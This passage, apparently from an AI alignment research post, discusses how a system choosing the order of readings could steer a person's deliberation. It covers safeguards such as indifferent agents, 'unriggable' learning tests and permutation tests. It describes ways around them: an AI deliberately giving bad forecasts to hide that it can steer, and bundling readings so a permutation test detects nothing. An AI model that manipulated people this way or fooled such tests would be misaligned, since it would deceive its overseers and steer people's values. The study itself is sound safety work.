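A sequencer has to predict the deliberator to steer them, so we could try to limit what it learns about that person. For instance, we could require it to fix the order before it finds out who the deliberator will be. This is difficult if the same system also has to learn what people value, as an AI computing CEV would. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI learning human values will inevitably learn about human irrationalities too, and could exploit them.

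Designers could have one system model Fred and another order his readings without seeing the model. The second system could still use general knowledge of how order affects people, which might be enough to sway a large population but would often fail to sway Fred. This separation would also make the second system a worse teacher, since it couldn't detect when Fred was lost and needed an easier text.

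It may be easier to remove the sequencer's motive. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent with no reason to manipulate which values it ends up with. The general idea is to compensate the agent for whatever it would lose if its values changed, so that every outcome of the learning is equally good for it. Such an agent wouldn't steer Fred on purpose, but it would also have no reason to avoid steering him by accident.

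Armstrong calls a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't expect to push the result in a particular direction, on average, by choosing which questions to ask. We could test for this in the 365 readings by asking the sequencer to forecast the verdict under several orders. If it gives a ban a 30 per cent chance under one order and an 80 per cent chance under another, it knows how to use the order to steer, whereas a forecast of 30 per cent under all of them would mean it doesn't. Testers could check the forecasts against runs with copies, though a sequencer that wanted to hide its ability could forecast badly on purpose.

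### Whether the safeguards only move the power

One objection to all these safeguards is that they only give the sequencer's power to someone else. Suppose a person always sides with whatever they read first. If they are given ten readings on a proposed ban, five for and five against, a random order gives each side an even chance. But if whoever chooses the readings picks seven for the ban and three against, a random order will lead the person to side with the ban 70 per cent of the time.

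Whoever divides the material into units can even defeat the permutation test. In the earlier example, a reader is given six readings and discounts any that go against their current leaning. If someone binds these into three pamphlets, each with a favourable reading followed by an opposing one, the reader ends at 77 per cent in all six possible orders of the pamphlets, so the test shows no effect of order. If each pamphlet began with the opposing reading instead, the reader would end at 23 per cent in all six.

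The person who combines the verdicts also has power. If 60 per cent of the copies support a ban, a simple majority rule gives a ban, but a two-thirds rule gives no verdict. Armstrong writes in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that making human values fully rigorous "is not value-free". He asks whether our drunken behaviour reveals our true values, and responds by asking whether we want it to. He adds that we will probably be sober when we decide.

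Someone must still choose the rule for combining verdicts, as the objection says, but that choice can carry much less power than choosing the order. Christiano uses bits of selection to measure how hard an attack is to find, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Choosing one order of ten items takes almost 22 bits, while choosing one of three rules for combining verdicts takes fewer than 2. People can also fix the rule before any copy has read anything and use it for every question, so that nobody can fit it to a particular verdict.

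These choices are also easier for other people to check. Anyone who reads the list can object that something is missing or that one side has seven items. A second person could divide the material differently, or shuffle the readings inside each pamphlet, and run the test again. But someone who looks at a single order of 365 readings can't tell what effect a different order would have had.

These advantages depend on dividing the powers among different people. A citizens' assembly could have one committee list the material and another draw the order. In HCH, Hugh and his copies write the questions, but a single AI system might imitate all the copies, search the literature and schedule the answers. An AI that computed CEV might choose the material, divide it up, simulate the people and combine their verdicts. Requiring such a system to use a random order would restrict it very little.
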